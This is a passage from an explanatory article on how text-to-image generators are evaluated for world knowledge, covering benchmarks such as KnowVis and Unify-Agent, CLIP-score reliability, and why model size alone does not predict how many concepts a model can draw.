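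None of these counts takes the training data into account. A model with 6 billion parameters whose captions name thousands of artists could imitate more of them than a model with 32 billion whose captions describe only what is visible. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), people judged the output of 14 models. Commercial systems did best overall, but Qwen-Image came closer to them on text-heavy images, which the paper attributes to how Qwen-Image's developers selected training data.

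### Tests of world knowledge

Several recent benchmarks test whether generators can correctly draw things that depend on facts the prompt doesn't state. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes a prompt about a convex lens, for which the picture must show parallel rays of light meeting on the far side. One part of the benchmark has 1,622 cases covering 240 points of knowledge. A vision-language model checks each picture against a list of requirements, and the picture passes only if it meets all of them. The model's verdicts agreed with human judgement in 88% of cases.

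Google's Nano Banana 2 did best among ten models. Midjourney V7 was among the weaker ones, although people rated its pictures highly for beauty. These results can't show the effect of size, because the developers of many commercial systems don't publish parameter counts.

Results from Yu and colleagues cast doubt on scaling studies that rely on the CLIP score. They compared several automatic scores with human judgements of pictures' factual accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the CLIP score's rank correlation with those judgements was 0.07 for natural science, −0.09 for formal science and 0.16 for human civilisation. A model's CLIP score could therefore rise with size without its pictures becoming more factually accurate.

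A second experiment tested whether the models failed because they couldn't draw the right picture or because they didn't know what it should contain. The researchers rewrote 240 prompts as direct visual instructions that included the relevant facts. The share of pictures that passed rose from 27.1% to 40.8% overall, and from 33.3% to 66.7% for prompts that had depended on recalling an unstated fact. In many of these cases, the models could evidently draw what was needed once the prompt described it. As with "octothorpe", a model may lack the link from a name to something it can already draw. Rewriting also changed how demanding the instructions were, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the two causes.

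*KnowVis* tests only part of a model's range. Many of its cases involve diagrams, labels and relations, and the models did worse on these than on drawing the right objects. A model could fail to show how a lens bends light and still draw thousands of birds, buildings and painters' styles. Other benchmarks come closer to testing how many concepts a model can draw. According to *Unify-Agent* (2026), three of them, T2I-FactualBench, KITTEN and WISE, show that image generators struggle with concepts that require specific knowledge.

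*Unify-Agent* proposes gathering evidence about a rare person or object while generating the picture, which doesn't require a larger model. Such a system may draw a landmark that wasn't in its training data. Its benchmark score then reflects what it can look up as well as what its weights contain.
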